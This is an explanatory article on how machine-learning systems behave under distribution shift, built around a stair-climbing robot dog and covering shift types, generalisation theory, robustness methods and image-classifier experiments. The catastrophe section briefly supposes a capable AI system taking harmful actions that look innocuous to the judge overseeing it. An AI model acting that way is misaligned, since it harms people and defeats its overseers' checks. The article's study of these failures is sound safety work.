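# How AI systems behave in situations they were not trained for, and why developers have neglected the problem

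## What counts as a situation a system was not trained for

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes, and people then use them in a wider range of situations than the examples cover. Suppose engineers train a four-legged robot to climb stairs. It practises on staircases of every common shape until it rarely stumbles. Later, it starts up a staircase with a fire on the upper landing, which it never encountered in practice. How learned systems behave in such situations, and how much their makers can find out beforehand, is an old problem in machine learning. Researchers mostly call it distribution shift.

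In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending*, Huang, Huang and Hou (2026) trained a similar robot in simulation. They taught a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, to go up and down straight, L-shaped and spiral stairs, so that such robots could search burning buildings for victims. All of the simulated stairs were intact. The researchers acknowledge that a fire may damage or obstruct stairs, and they leave harsh conditions and the physical robot to future work.

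### How a system learns, and what its test can measure

The robot dog's policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. It receives the robot's speed, tilt, joint positions and goal location, along with a height map of the surrounding ground, mostly a grid of 21 by 21 points. It outputs target positions for 12 joints. A formula awards points, chiefly for getting closer to the goal along the middle of the stairs, and deducts them for collisions, jerky movement and strain on the motors. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that earned more points become more likely. After many rounds, the policy scores well on average across the staircases in the simulator.

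Those staircases, together with how often each sort comes up, make up the training distribution: the range of situations, with their frequencies, that supplied the training examples. The customary check is an in-distribution test, which uses fresh examples from the same source. It is a useful check, because it exposes a system that has merely memorised its examples. But imagine two robots that climb ordinary stairs identically, one of which would turn back from flames while the other would not. An in-distribution test gives them the same score, however many runs it includes, because no run contains a flame. (If the source did contain an occasional fire, a test of ordinary size would probably still miss it.)

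The blind spot can also hide much simpler faults. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a robotics practitioner describes a policy that predicted movements on held-out data with low error but, in use, could not get the robot to start moving. The policy had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. It continued whatever the joints were already doing, which works only if the robot is already moving.

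This kind of testing assumes that training data, test data and the data a system receives in use all come from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They write that developers often make this assumption and that it fails when an autonomous system leaves a controlled setting.

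### Four ways the world can differ from the examples

If X is the input and Y is the right answer (for the robot, the right action), the training distribution assigns a probability P(X, Y) to every pairing of the two. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use. P(X, Y) equals P(X) times P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how common an input is and P(Y | X) describes which action is right for it. It also equals P(Y) times P(X | Y), where P(Y) describes how often an action is right and P(X | Y) describes what the input looks like when it is. The textbook kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

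In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the rule relating inputs to outputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, smoke might dim the robot's camera image. The robot should still place its foot the same way on a dimly lit step, but it has had no practice with dim steps. Hodge and colleagues list several everyday causes, including blurred cameras, more fog than the designers planned for, and data that were too dangerous to collect, a problem that applies directly to fires.

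Label shift changes how often each answer is correct, so P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Suppose that 1 in 100 landings in training was blocked, and that a blocked landing is twice as likely as a clear one to produce a smudged image. A smudged image in training then meant a blocked landing only about 2% of the time, so it made sense to keep climbing. In a burning building where half the landings are blocked, blocked landings look the same as they did in training, but a smudged image now means a blocked landing two-thirds of the time. Continuing to climb no longer makes sense.

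Concept shift is a change in the rule, so that the same input now requires a different action. A robot whose only input is a height map receives the same numbers from a burning staircase as from a cold one until the steps collapse, but the right response has changed from climbing to retreating. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes of the rule. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which the probabilities of the two answers to a yes-or-no task are swapped for every input. A system that did well before the swap must then do badly, however competent it is in general.

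The remaining kind of situation involves a type of thing that never appeared in the training examples. If the robot's perception software sorts what it detects into steps, walls, people and furniture, it has no category for a flame and will probably label it as one of those four. Many authors call this semantic shift.

Papers define the types of shift differently, which matters when comparing them. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as any change in P(Y), while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats concept shift and semantic shift under one heading. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) held constant. Under that definition, label frequencies can change only if the distribution of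 inputs changes, so label shift is a special case of covariate shift.

For a system that acts, a shift can also change what its actions bring about. Hodge and colleagues report a distinction between sensory shifts, which alter only what the system observes, and shifts that alter how the world responds. Nightfall is a sensory shift. Water from the sprinklers changes how the world responds, because a foot that used to grip the steps now slides, though the steps may look much the same. A real fire would bring smoke, blocked landings, wet steps and flames together, so the categories are mainly useful for working out which part of the system will fail.

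### What the robot might do

The robot's training may carry over, so that it still acts correctly in a situation that the training distribution does not contain or makes extremely rare. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Otherwise, there are three outcomes to distinguish.

A robot may lose its ability to climb in a situation it was not trained for. *Versatile Locomotion Skills for Hexapod Robots* (2024) describes a physical six-legged robot on staircases at the University of California, Berkeley. With a policy that had only practised walking on flat ground, the robot crashed down the stairs. With a stair-climbing policy, it sometimes got stuck on the last step, where the camera no longer showed any stairs and the policy moved the legs as if on level floor.

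The robot may instead climb perfectly well, but into the flames. During training, its makers always wanted it to reach the top, so it earned the same points whether it learned to "reach the top" or to "reach the top if it is safe to be there". This is called goal misgeneralisation: the system stays competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Huang and colleagues' policy receives no measure of heat or smoke, and its network produces identical movements from identical inputs. If the fire left the height map unchanged, the robot dog would climb exactly as it did in the simulator. This is arguably worse than a fall on the stairs, which would stop the robot before it reached the fire.

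The last possibility is that the robot recognises that something is wrong and stops. Recognising an unfamiliar situation, whether or not the system can handle it, is called OOD detection. The system's fallback is what it does next, such as stopping, handing over control or asking a person.

An observer can easily mistake one outcome for another. On the tallest steps in their tests, Huang and colleagues' robot dogs often hesitated and did not go up. The researchers guess that staying put earned more points than the dogs could expect from an attempt that might end in a fall. That explanation does not involve noticing that the steps were unusual, even though the hesitation looks like caution. Conversely, a system can seem unaware of a hazard it has identified. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), which tested robots controlled by large language models, one model tried to warn the researchers about some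 stairs, but it moved closer to take a photograph and drove the robot over the edge because it lacked the control to keep clear.

Nor is a halt always safe. A robot that freezes halfway up a burning staircase may block the way out.

A rule about fires would help, but it would not cover floods, gas leaks or other hazards left off the list. The *Butter-Bench* robot had also driven down stairs because the model had no information that it was on wheels. Once the researchers supplied that information, the model began to avoid stairs. They add that listing every such constraint in advance would not be feasible for a more complex system.

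### Accidents and attacks

A situation may fall outside a robot's training distribution by chance, as a fire might, or because an attacker designed it. An attacker could stick tape on a flight of steps, watch what happens, and try other patterns until the robot's camera misjudges an edge. To assess natural novelty, one asks how often unusual conditions arise and how badly the system does in them. An attacker can seek out inputs that would be very unlikely by chance, and will look again after each repair, so one asks instead for the worst input that somebody can find. Researchers generally treat the two separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test environments from DeepMind, lists distributional shift and adversaries as separate problems. The two can overlap, however. Spam changes over the years partly because fashions change and partly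 because spammers want to get past the filters.

### A matter of degree, and of which features count

A situation can be out-of-distribution to different degrees. Researchers speak of near and far shifts, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* notes that the distinction mostly reflects how difficult a shift is and is not a strict measurement. The robot dog offers a mild case. In the second stage of its training the steps rose to 12 cm, and the tests went up to 14 cm. The success rate dropped sharply at 14 cm, just outside the training range. The results do not show whether the unfamiliar height or the fear-of-falling arithmetic caused the drop.

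Distance also depends on what one measures. A new red carpet on the stairs changes almost every pixel of a robot's camera image but not how the robot should climb, while a fire behind a closed door at the top may change hardly any pixels but completely change what the robot should do. If the robot has only a height map, neither change appears in its input. Adding a thermometer turns the fire from a concept shift into an unfamiliar input, which the robot has some chance of detecting. So to call a situation out-of-distribution, one also has to specify which features the system receives and which of them bear on the right action. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues on related grounds that a detector should characterise the shift as well as flag it, since different shifts carry different risks and need different remedies.

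The phrase can also refer either to situations missing from the training data or to situations outside the system's intended use. Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its domain, and the maker can fairly say that it never promised to handle one. A rare European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images lies inside the domain, but the detector may still not have learned it. Similarly, a fire is outside the domain of a robot that carries parcels between floors but central to that of a robot that searches burning buildings, so a training programme without fires would omit the conditions the search robot is built for.

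### How researchers came to state the problem

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers were working on these questions in the 2000s. In the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (MIT Press, 2009), Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observed that textbook methods assumed identical training and test distributions, and that any real-world data analysis probably suffers when the two differ. Their example was a spam filter that took years to develop, by which time the spam had changed. According to the book's cover, the subject had received "relatively little attention in the machine learning community until recently". In one chapter, the philosopher David Corfield links it to the older puzzle of which regularities in past experience one may project onto new cases. His answer relies on background knowledge and on finding causes that hold in both the past and new cases.

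Much of the technical work in the book concerned covariate shift, and a popular remedy was to reweight the training examples. If spiral stairs make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the stairs in use, each spiral example is given four times its original weight. This method can't correct for the absence of burning staircases from the training data, because there are no examples to reweight.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject into the study of AI accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. In its examples of distributional shift, the robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well and then uses them in an office, or it meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*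 (Sodhani, 2018) adds the example of a pot plant that the robot throws out as rubbish.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system trained on one distribution to often perform well on another, and to recognise when it was performing badly, ideally then acting conservatively or asking a human. They emphasised this recognition because some of them had seen their own speech recognisers do poorly on noisy recordings while staying highly confident. They also objected to relying on the covariate shift assumption, under which P(Y | X) stays the same in the new conditions. No one can test that assumption without knowing the right answers in those conditions, so it can fail silently. Most machine-learning systems, they wrote, come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical.

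They acknowledged a sizable body of earlier work on the problem, but called the next step mostly unexplored, namely how an acting system should respond once it has detected unfamiliar conditions. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a podcast conversation from the same summer, Amodei said that recognising novelty seemed possible, and that the aim was to recognise it and then be appropriately cautious. Sodhani wrote more bluntly in a summary that detection helps to prevent mistakes but does not prepare a system for the unforeseen.

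*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 essay, describes a move from single-purpose robot policies, such as one that climbs stairs, to general-purpose robot foundation models. One can check the settings of the robot dog's simulator to confirm that it contained no fire. It is much harder to confirm that fire is absent from the vast and mixed collection of data used to train a foundation model. That data may well include footage of a burning staircase, though it almost certainly doesn't include a robot trying to climb one.

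## What theory says about behaviour outside the training data

The robot dog's network turns any input into movements, so the robot will do something on a burning staircase even though it has never practised on one. According to learning theory, without further assumptions, good performance on the training examples puts only very weak limits on what the robot might do there.

### Training minimises an average

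To train a policy, engineers need a number for how badly it did in each situation. Call this number the loss, with 0 for a perfect climb and 1 for a complete failure. (The robot dog's points do the same job with the sign reversed.) Training searches for a policy whose average loss, or risk, is low:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the policy, X is the situation, Y is the right action, and E_P is the average over the training distribution P. Each kind of situation therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training.

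Suppose that one training climb in 10 million involves a fire. Failing in every fire adds only 0.0000001 to a policy's risk. An adjustment that prevents one failure in every 100,000 ordinary climbs lowers the risk by 100 times as much, so training favours it even if it makes the policy fail in every fire. In practice, fires may have no direct influence on training, because a run of a million climbs would probably not include one.

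Engineers can give fires more weight by penalising failures in them more heavily. If walking into flames incurred a loss of 1 million, those same rare fires would contribute 0.1 to the average loss, which is enough to matter. But the penalty takes effect only when a fire occurs in training. The simulator that Huang and colleagues used has no fires, so their policy's behaviour in one would depend entirely on what it learned from intact stairs.

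### Two policies with identical records

Suppose two robots behave identically on staircases without fire, but only one would turn back from flames. If the training and test data contain no fires, both robots get the same training loss and the same test score. Which robot training produces therefore depends on something other than the data, such as the design of the network, its random starting values or the training algorithm's tendency to find simple rules first. Researchers call this underspecification and have demonstrated it in trained image classifiers.

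Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), proves that no learning procedure can guarantee the right actions in situations that never occur in training if nothing restricts what those actions might be. The proof constructs two problems that share every training example but require opposite actions in the unseen situations. For instance, a parcel company might want its robot to retreat from a fire, while a rescue service wants its robot to press on and look for victims. If both robots train on the same fire-free stairs, the learning procedure receives the same data and produces the same policy. Whatever that policy does in an unseen situation is wrong for at least one of the two customers. If unseen situations make up 40% of those in a burning building, the two customers' error rates add up to at least 40%, so the policy acts wrongly in at least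 20% of situations for at least one of them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a system will act correctly outside its training data, but this does not mean the system will fail there. The range of right actions in an unfamiliar situation is usually restricted by facts that also hold in familiar ones. For example, gravity works the same way in a burning building as in any other. Zhao concludes that theorists should state, test and exploit assumptions about how situations will differ from the training data, since no algorithm can withstand every such shift.

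### Correcting for shifts that the data cover

When the situations in use also occur in training, only at different frequencies, makers can correct for the difference. Let p(X) and q(X) be the probabilities of a situation in training and in use, and let Q be the distribution in use. If the right actions stay the same, the risk in use is

R_Q(f) = E_P[(q(X) / p(X)) × loss(f(X), Y)]

This is an average over the training examples, with each loss multiplied by q/p. If spiral stairs again make up 10% of training and 40% of use, they get a weight of 4, while straight stairs, which fall from 90% to 60%, get a weight of ⅔. A policy that fails on 2% of straight stairs and 20% of spiral ones has a risk of 3.8% in training. The weighted average is 0.9 × ⅔ × 2% + 0.1 × 4 × 20% = 9.2%, which is exactly the policy's risk in use.

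The formula works only if every situation that can occur in use has a non-zero probability in training, since q/p is undefined where p is zero. The rule that links situations to right answers must also be the same in training and in use. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include this second condition in the definition of this kind of problem.

The method becomes less reliable well before that point. If one training climb in 10 million involves a fire, but half of the climbs in use do, each fire example gets a weight of 5 million. If a training run of a million climbs included one fire, the estimate would depend mostly on that climb. If the run included none, the estimate would not account for fires.

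### Bounds on how much worse a system can do

Even when makers cannot calculate the risk in use, they may be able to limit it. For losses between 0 and 1,

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of outcomes. In the example of the spiral stairs it is 0.3, and the policy's risk rose by 0.054, well within the limit. If the two distributions do not overlap at all, the distance is 1. The bound then establishes only that the risk in use lies somewhere between 0 and 1, which was true from the start.

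More data from the training distribution does not reduce the error caused by a change in conditions. In lecture slides, Tian (2024) bounds a classifier's error in use by the sum of four terms: the lowest error any available classifier could achieve in use, the error from learning from a limited sample, the change in the rule linking inputs to labels, and the total variation distance between the input distributions in training and in use. Only the second term shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

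Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a similar bound and point out two drawbacks. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between them, including differences that could never lead the system into a mistake. They replace it with a measure tailored to the system. For a system that chooses between two answers, such as climbing and retreating, their bound is

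R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here h is any classifier in H, the set of classifiers that training could produce. For each pair of classifiers in H, we can compare how often the two disagree in training conditions with how often they disagree in the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates in the two conditions that any single classifier in H achieves.

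The proof compares h with g, the classifier that achieves this lowest total. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in training, and in training they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error rate of h in the new conditions is therefore at most its error rate in training, plus the error rates of g in both conditions, plus ½d, which is the bound.

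Developers can estimate d without knowing any right answers, because it depends only on inputs from the two conditions. Ben-David and colleagues approximate a closely related measure by training a separate classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Calculating λ, however, requires the right answers in the new conditions, which developers don't have, so they have to assume that λ is small. For a spam filter that moves from one user to another, this means assuming that users mostly agree on what counts as spam.

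λ can be large even when d and the training error are both 0. If a robot has only a height map, a fire changes the right action but not the input, so d is 0, and the robot's training error may be 0 as well. But any classifier that is right in training is wrong in the fire, and vice versa, so λ is 1. The robot would walk into the fire even though everything its makers can measure looks perfect.

If the robot also has a thermometer, H can include a classifier that climbs when the stairs are cool and retreats when they are hot, so λ falls to 0. That classifier always agrees with "always climb" in training and always disagrees with it in the fire, so ½d rises to 1. The bound still gives no guarantee for a robot that trained without fires, but its makers can now tell from the inputs that something has changed.

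One technique, domain-adversarial learning, is meant to reduce d by training the network to discard whatever distinguishes the new inputs from the old ones. Zhao warns that this can increase λ if the discarded information is relevant to the right answer. The robot's network, for example, could learn to discard the thermometer reading.

Training is safer when it includes a few labelled examples from the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α × (error in new conditions) + (1 − α) × (error in old conditions), with α between 0 and 1. They show that this weighted error differs from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), where d measures the distance between the two sets of conditions and λ is the lowest combined error that any single model under consideration achieves on both. A higher α makes the distance matter less but puts more weight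 on a small sample. In their sentiment-classification task, well-chosen intermediate values of α worked better than using only old examples, using only new ones or weighting every example equally.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose the robot completes a million climbs without failing. If it fails independently with probability F on each climb, the chance of n climbs without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a million climbs, that chance drops to 5% when F is about 3 in a million, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in a million. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

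If fires occur once in 10 million climbs, a robot that walked into every one would fail 0.1 times per million climbs, a thirtieth of the rate that the test cannot rule out. The test has only about a 10% chance of including a fire. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the makers would need about 30 million climbs. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 5% of fires, they would need about 60 fires without a failure, which means some 600 million climbs. Building some staircases and setting fire to them would be far cheaper, but the makers could only plan that test if someone had thought of fires.

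In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the best case, where automated cars caused no deaths, they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

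Google's test fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It adds about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it will have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But these miles were not free of deaths. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a Tucson news report on Waymo's crash record, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The benchmark for human drivers also includes such deaths, regardless of fault. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

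The mileage is much more informative about common failures. Kalra and Paddock expected that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate reliability on injuries and crashes, at least if the cars had none. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but Clubic reports that researchers at an American insurers' institute also found far fewer injury crashes per mile. They also found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers across all the areas they studied, but 4% higher in Austin.

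A large total mileage can therefore provide little evidence about particular conditions. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but 5.4 million in Atlanta, about a fiftieth of what Kalra and Paddock's best case requires. The mileage relevant to an unusual event in Atlanta might be close to zero.

This arithmetic also assumes that conditions in use match those of the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, accepts that this is normally wrong but defends such calculations because they expose claims that would lack enough evidence even under ideal conditions. It also objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing anyone knows about it. Engineers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so a more realistic calculation would start from the confidence those precautions justify and work out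 how much the driving adds to it.

### Preparing for the worst case

Since averages can hide rare situations, makers can instead train a system to do as well as possible under the worst conditions they consider plausible. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the policy that solves

min_f max_{Q in U} E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]

where U is a set of distributions. For each policy f, the inner step finds the distribution in U under which that policy does worst. The outer step picks the policy whose worst result is least bad.

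In group DRO, U consists of groups within the training data, such as straight and spiral stairs. The policy that fails on 2% of straight stairs and 20% of spiral ones has an average risk of 3.8% in training, against 6.2% for one that fails on 6% and 8%, so ordinary training would favour it. Group DRO would favour the second policy, because its failure rate in the worst group is 8% instead of 20%.

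Developers have to choose U, and group DRO offers no protection against a fire if no group contains one. They can also define U as every distribution within some distance r of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordinary training, their bound on the excess loss in new conditions grows in proportion to the distance from the training conditions, and they give an example in which the loss grows that fast. For DRO, the bound depends on the distance from the new conditions to the nearest distribution in U, and on a penalty for caution that grows with r. The distance r has to be large enough for U to include the burning building, but if it is too large, the robot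 may refuse to use safe stairs.

These bounds also assume a limit on how quickly the loss can change as the situation changes, so they would be of little use for stairs that hold the robot's weight at one temperature and collapse at a slightly higher one.

Li and colleagues compare distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with robust satisficing, in which developers set an acceptable loss and training limits how fast the loss can grow beyond it as conditions change. In their analysis, DRO does better when developers know how large the shift in conditions will be but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when developers know the direction but greatly underestimate the size. Li and colleagues write that reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift.

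### When one failure is too many

Whether all this caution is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single failure does. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A parcel robot that occasionally scuffs a wall is in such a situation. When the building changes, the robot may do badly for a while, but its makers can retrain it on what happened. The total damage stays small while it adapts, so they do not have to anticipate the change or prepare for it.

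Christiano also gives a formal version. Over T decisions, the system's total result should fall short of an aligned system's, meaning one that acts as people intend, by at most a constant times ρ × k × √T. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can worsen the result, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows, falling to a tenth when T is 100 times as large. Training provably meets such a bound when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks do not satisfy that condition, and Christiano offers an informal argument for them.

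For a robot that searches burning buildings, ρ includes human lives. The formula still holds, but the loss it permits is too large for it to be useful, and retraining after the first fire cannot help the people who were in it. Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano points out that many small decisions could add up to serious harm if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing.

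Researchers have formulated a problem for high-stakes situations called learning with catastrophes, where a catastrophe is an event so bad that even one is unacceptable. During training, developers can show a judge any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that never took place, and the judge decides whether it is catastrophic. A sequence counts as catastrophic only if it contains a terrible decision made in response to plausible observations. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the judge. Developers want the system to have a very low probability of catastrophe and to earn high reward otherwise.

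In this formulation, an imagined fire can be as useful as a real one, so it matters much less that fires are rare. With unlimited computing power, developers could run the policy in every possible environment, penalise each catastrophe and repeat until none remained. Because there are far too many environments to do this, adversarial training instead uses a second learned system, which is rewarded for finding environments where the policy fails.

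But if the simulator cannot produce flames, the second system cannot find them either. The formulation also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens, which is doubtful if stairs can collapse without warning. And the judge must recognise a catastrophe, which may be difficult when a very capable system takes harmful actions that look innocuous.

### Assumptions that make generalisation possible

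The impossibility results concern arbitrary shifts, but real shifts usually leave something unchanged. Zhao describes a simple case in which a core feature determines the right answer in every environment, while a spurious feature matches that answer more often in some environments than in others.

Suppose that the robot has to judge whether a landing is clear. It can use its depth sensor, or it can check whether the landing's lamp is on, because staff usually switch off the lamps on blocked landings. The sensor's relation to obstacles is a matter of physics, whereas the lamp's depends on the habits of the staff. Imagine these results from two training buildings:

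| The policy relies on | Errors in building 1 | Errors in building 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Depth sensor | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Ordinary training would favour the lamp, which is a shortcut. Group DRO would too, because 5% is better than 8%. If a fire then cut the power, every lamp would be off and the robot would treat every clear landing as blocked. The only sign of this problem in the training data is that the lamp is more reliable in one building than in the other.

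Two methods use that warning. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Risk extrapolation penalises variation in risk between environments, and with a large enough penalty it would select the depth sensor.

Both methods need several environments that differ in the right respect. If the lamps had been 99% reliable in both buildings, they would have looked as stable as the sensor. More buildings would not help unless staff habits varied among them, which is why Zhao treats the choice of training environments as one of the theorem's assumptions. The makers must also be right about what will stay stable. Thick smoke might disturb the depth sensor, and data from two smoke-free buildings would not show this. Zhao also cautions that although training foundation models on many sources often helps them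 in new settings, the conditions of use still differ from the training mixture.

Some theorists have recently tried to make such assumptions testable. Zhao describes an approach in which the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, and must either produce a low-risk classifier or reject the new inputs. The learner could then refuse in cases where it would otherwise fail without warning, but only if the shift is visible in the inputs. For example, a robot with only a height map would have no reason to refuse to climb burning stairs, because the map doesn't show fire.

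*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some scenarios no learning procedure can guarantee good detection of inputs from classes absent from the training data. A flame would be such an input for perception software trained to recognise only steps, walls, people and furniture. The paper also argues that the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and identifies cases in which detection is learnable.

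Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice even though the theoretical results are highly pessimistic. They consider two kinds of learnability. Broadly, uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability, the weaker requirement, is needed. For developers, such a guarantee could mean that enough data will eventually produce a good detector, without specifying beforehand how much is enough.

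## Experiments on image recognition and medical imaging

Theoretical bounds often allow anything from a slight loss of accuracy to complete failure, so researchers have also measured how AI systems perform when conditions change. They did much of this work with image classifiers, which choose a label for each picture from a fixed list. A teapot is still a teapot in fog, upside down or in a different kitchen, so experimenters know the correct label in the new conditions. They can also test hundreds of existing classifiers on the same new pictures.

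Many of these experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade competing for the highest accuracy on its test images.

### The same photographs, collected again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of low-resolution pictures. They repeated the steps used to make the original test sets, trying to change as little as possible. The new ImageNet test, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 photographs from the same website as the originals, uploaded at around the same time. The researchers paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

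Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 83% to 72%. When classifiers were allowed five guesses per image, the best one dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress.

Chance could not explain this, since it would normally shift a score on 10,000 images by a point at most. Another suspect was the constant reuse of the old test images, because researchers might have tuned their classifiers to the quirks of those particular pictures. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

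new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. A small difference in how people selected the photographs could therefore lower a good classifier's accuracy by 11 points, even though the team was trying to avoid one.

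### Fog, blur and unusual angles

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which deliberately applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test images, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes camera noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and the blockiness of heavily compressed files. Developers may train on extra pictures and other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 because they want to measure how accurately a classifier labels images with kinds of damage it was not trained on.

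Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the score for each kind compares a classifier with AlexNet, an older neural network:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The average over all 15 kinds of damage is 100% for AlexNet by definition, and it was 76.7% for ResNet-50, a more accurate network. On clean images, ResNet-50 had cut the error rate much further, from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how many errors the damage added to those a classifier already made on clean images, and on that measure networks had barely improved since AlexNet. Results also varied widely by kind of damage. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, but 89% as many when the picture looked as if it had been taken through frosted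 glass.

Training images also reflect photographers' habits. People rarely photograph a television from behind, for example, so classifiers get little training on that view. For ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, Barbu and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects such as chairs and teapots at odd angles, from odd viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. It contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), and shares 113 of those categories with ImageNet. The best classifiers did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

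That figure proved hard to interpret. Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the classifiers had received whole, cluttered scenes and had to guess which object the label referred to. ImageNet pictures often show a single object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that much of the drop disappeared when Borji isolated the object. Clutter and background therefore accounted for much of a drop that people might otherwise attribute to unusual angles.

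However, viewing angle does matter on its own. *Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of three-dimensional computer models, tested this by rendering each object from 12 random directions on a plain background, keeping everything but the angle the same. Classifiers often recognised an object from its best angle but not from others.

### Shifts found in practice

People who use classifiers at work rarely need to identify upside-down teapots, so it was unclear how much these results mattered to them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the change in conditions came from a real application, such as a move from one hospital to another.

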